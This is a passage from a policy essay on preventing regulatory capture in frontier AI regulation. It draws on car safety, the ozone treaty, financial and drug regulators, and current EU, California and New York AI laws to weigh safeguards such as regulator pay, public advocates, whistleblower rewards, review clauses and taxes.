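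By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion* (2022). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives 2066 as the expected date of ozone recovery over Antarctica and 2040 for most of the world. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) blamed unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. A more lasting problem is the Montreal Protocol's exemption for chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, which negotiators allowed because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery.

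### Why these rules worked

Car safety and ozone had several advantages that frontier AI mostly lacks:

| | Cars | Ozone layer | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable harm** | The government has counted fatal crashes since 1975 | Scientists measure ozone directly | Officials can count incidents but not catastrophes that haven't happened |
| **Visible victims** | Tens of thousands of deaths a year | Few identifiable victims, but a frightening "hole" | Few so far from the gravest risks |
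| **Independent knowledge** | Crash records and government tests | An international scientific panel | Some government testing, but companies hold most of the evidence |
| **Compliance that outsiders can check** | An official can buy a car and crash it | Air samples can reveal illegal production | An official can check that a safety framework exists, but not easily that a model is safe |

The ability to check compliance mattered again in 2018, when scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Such checks need steady funding, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

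An organised group also stood to gain from each rule. Insurers paid for injuries, so State Farm had a reason to sue over airbags, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. Support from such groups partly solved Olson's problem of a public too scattered to defend itself. Supporters of AI regulation could find similar allies among insurers that cover cyberattacks or hospitals that want reliable software. These allies' interests won't always match the public's, so legislators also need safeguards that work when the two differ.

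### Expertise and money

An agency without its own experts has to rely on the industry's experts. Wei and colleagues recommend better salaries for regulators, publicly owned computing infrastructure and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. They call these recommendations preliminary and based them on interviews and earlier research rather than tests.

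There is good evidence that higher pay helps with recruitment. In 2011 a Mexican government programme advertised similar jobs at randomly chosen salaries. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi found that offering a third more attracted abler applicants who were no less public-spirited. Ability matters because an agency can't question a developer's evidence if nobody there understands it, though the experiment doesn't show that better-paid officials resist industry pressure. Hiring 200 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. A national government could afford that, but politicians may not want to pay officials more than the US president, who earns $400,000.

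Companies can also weaken an agency by persuading legislators to cut its budget. To prevent this, Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the central bank instead of through annual votes. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress cut the bureau's maximum draw by almost half. Guaranteed funding makes cuts harder but can't rule them out. Legislators also find it harder to rein in an agency with guaranteed funding if it becomes too strict.

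Fees from the industry are another option, but they can make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. American drug companies have paid for reviews since 1992, which let the FDA hire more staff and decide faster. The fees expire every five years, so the agency has to negotiate each renewal with the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former bank regulator, had a worse arrangement because its funding came from banks that could choose a different regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. A levy on AI developers would be safer if every developer above a certain size had to pay it and none could choose who received it.

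### Someone to argue for the public

Most American states pay a lawyer or an office to represent consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The advocate can hire experts, question the company's figures and appeal. Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving Florida's advocate produced most of electricity customers' savings from rate cuts between 1976 and 2002. Some of those cuts might have happened anyway, but the advocate's office cost very little compared with the savings.

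Daniel Schwarcz studied similar programmes in insurance for Carpenter and Moss's book and concluded that they can help prevent capture if legislators design them well. A public advocate on AI would have a harder job than one for electricity customers, who mostly want lower bills. People affected by AI may want safety, privacy, cheaper services or protection for their jobs, and one office can't argue for all of these equally. A legislature could give the advocate a narrower task, such as challenging the evidence that a model is safe. More participants would also slow decisions, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

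The public can also follow the process if officials have to publish their meetings and the comments they receive. Such records made it possible to count how many of the European Commission's AI meetings were with industry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to be slightly effective, while another praised two American disclosure laws because the government enforces them strictly. Publishing records costs little, but companies may move their conversations to dinners and phone calls, so the rules should cover those too.

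### People who leave and people who speak up

A waiting period stops officials from joining or lobbying for the industry immediately after they leave government. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that fewer senior Senate staff became lobbyists after Congress tightened its restrictions on them in 2007. This shows that people obeyed the rule, but not that policy improved.

The prospect of an industry job can even make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were. The pattern was weaker for lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC.

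Waiting periods can also deter the technical experts whom the government needs to hire. A sensible compromise would be a short, paid waiting period that applies only to jobs at companies the official dealt with. It would also need competent enforcers, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know what different jobs at an AI company involve.

Whistleblowers can reveal what companies hide from regulators, auditors and the public. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. In health care, the law often pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, so the difference suggests that rewards help, though health care frauds may also be easier for employees to spot. Among the whistleblowers whose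 names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs or suffered at work.

Rewards may attract false or trivial reports, and an employee could leak information that helps criminals or competitors. A confidential channel to a regulator reduces the risk of such leaks, but it works only if the regulator has staff who can judge the reports. This is another reason to pay for expertise.

### Expiry dates and second opinions

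An expiry date forces a legislature to decide whether a rule is still worth having. In the 1970s and 1980s, most American states adopted laws that required regular reviews of their agencies, including boards that license occupations. The reviews seldom removed barriers to entry, and licence holders turned up to defend their licences, as Olson would have predicted. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

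An expiry date can end a useful rule by accident. In July 2023 the federal programme that made chemical plants guard against terrorism lapsed, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator's objection stopped a quick vote. A company that dislikes an AI safety law would find it easier to get rid of if the law expired every three years, because the company would only have to block the renewal.

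Reviewing a law regularly is safer than having it expire automatically. Kahane reports that the car safety regulator has published 82 evaluations of safety technologies since 1975, using data on real crashes. The Montreal Protocol has a standing scientific panel, and hundreds of experts contributed to its latest report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Governments used the panel's early findings to tighten the treaty. An AI law could likewise remain in force while requiring an independent review every two years and a public response from the regulator.

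When two regulators have power over the same company, it has to win over both. American state and federal officials take turns examining many of the same banks, which let Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compare them in 2014. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did, so a bank that had won over its state regulator would still have faced a stricter federal one.

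The benefit of having two regulators depends on how independent they are. If each misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they rely on the same test results from the developer, both could miss it close to 30% of the time. Two regulators also mean more paperwork, which is harder for small firms to handle, and each regulator may assume that the other is checking. The regulators could avoid some of the duplication by sharing reports but testing separately. The company must not be able to choose between the regulators, or they may compete to be lenient.

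### Taxes in place of detailed rules

A tax leaves officials fewer details to negotiate. Faivre and Cen argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that taxes could discourage harmful activity, compensate people who lose from AI and fund regulators. Even small firms already know how to file taxes, so they might not need new compliance staff. A tax bill can also pass the US Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills effectively need 60 of the 100 votes.

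Taxes work best on harm that officials can measure. In 1992 Sweden began charging power plants for nitrogen oxide emissions and returned the money to the plants according to how much energy they produced. Emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the next 15 years or so. At first the charge covered only large plants because the measuring equipment was expensive.

The danger of a new model is harder to measure than a data centre's electricity use. If training a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a tax equal to the expected damage would be $1 billion. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the right tax could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, and companies would lobby over the estimate instead of the rule. A rich company might also pay the tax and train the model anyway. Taxes are therefore better suited to dealing with electricity and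 water use, or funding an agency, than to preventing a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies could move their computing abroad, and that politics could distort a tax like any other rule.

### A new agency, and what the laws contain now

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with a wide remit to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They argue that laws aimed at a few frontier developers will be incomplete, because AI also depends on cloud computing, app stores and data markets that Congress never properly regulated.

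Their proposal competes with one from Demis Hassabis, who suggested an industry-run body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal laws and the SEC supervises it. They also cite Better Markets, an advocacy group that doubts whether FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. The reply is persuasive because an AI version would have no comparable law to enforce and no comparable agency supervising it.

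An agency that deals with many industries is normally harder for one of them to dominate. Breadth would protect this one less than usual, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon operate in several of the markets it would cover. A broad remit would also give more trades a reason to seek the agency's protection, which is Ball's objection to a central regulator. Barring the agency from considering the effect on existing firms or professions when it judges safety would reduce that risk.

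Current AI laws contain some of the safeguards:

| Safeguard | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Independent expertise** | The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can warn the regulator about dangerous models; Illinois will require independent auditors |
| **Open records** | California will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, although the reports themselves stay confidential |
| **Whistleblower protection** | California protects employees who work on the gravest risks; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |
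| **Reviews** | California reviews its definitions every year; the European Commission must regularly evaluate the AI Act |
| **More than one regulator** | The Commission and national authorities divide the work in the EU; several American states regulate the same developers |

California's and New York's frontier laws don't pay for a consumer advocate, and they leave waiting periods to general ethics rules. Because the laws mostly require disclosure, these gaps matter much less now than they would if officials could block a model. With that power, a single decision could be worth billions of dollars to a developer or its rivals.

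### When one safeguard undermines another

Some safeguards protect against both kinds of capture. Competent staff can recognise both a useless rule that keeps out newcomers and a weak test that lets a dangerous model through. Advocates, open records and whistleblowers also help, because they give the public more information without changing how much power the regulator has.

Safeguards that limit the regulator's power, such as expiry dates, exemptions for small firms and deadlines, make it harder for incumbents to use a rule against newcomers, but they also give companies more ways to escape a rule that the public needs. A size threshold, for example, exempts start-ups, but companies can lobby to raise it until it exempts almost everyone.

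Deadlines stop an agency from keeping an entrant waiting for years, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with World Airways. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's team found a similar pattern in a further study in 2012. An AI regulator could be allowed to extend a deadline once if it published its reasons. If it still had not decided, the case could go to an independent panel, so that neither the newcomer nor the public would automatically lose because of the delay.

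Outside review of new rules can have the same bias. A White House office checks whether the benefits of major American regulations justify their costs, and this review can stop a rule that mainly protects incumbents. But when captured officials keep an agency from acting, the office has no new rule to check. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the office also examine agencies' refusals to act. For AI, that would mean asking a regulator to justify leaving a known danger unregulated as carefully as it justifies a new requirement.
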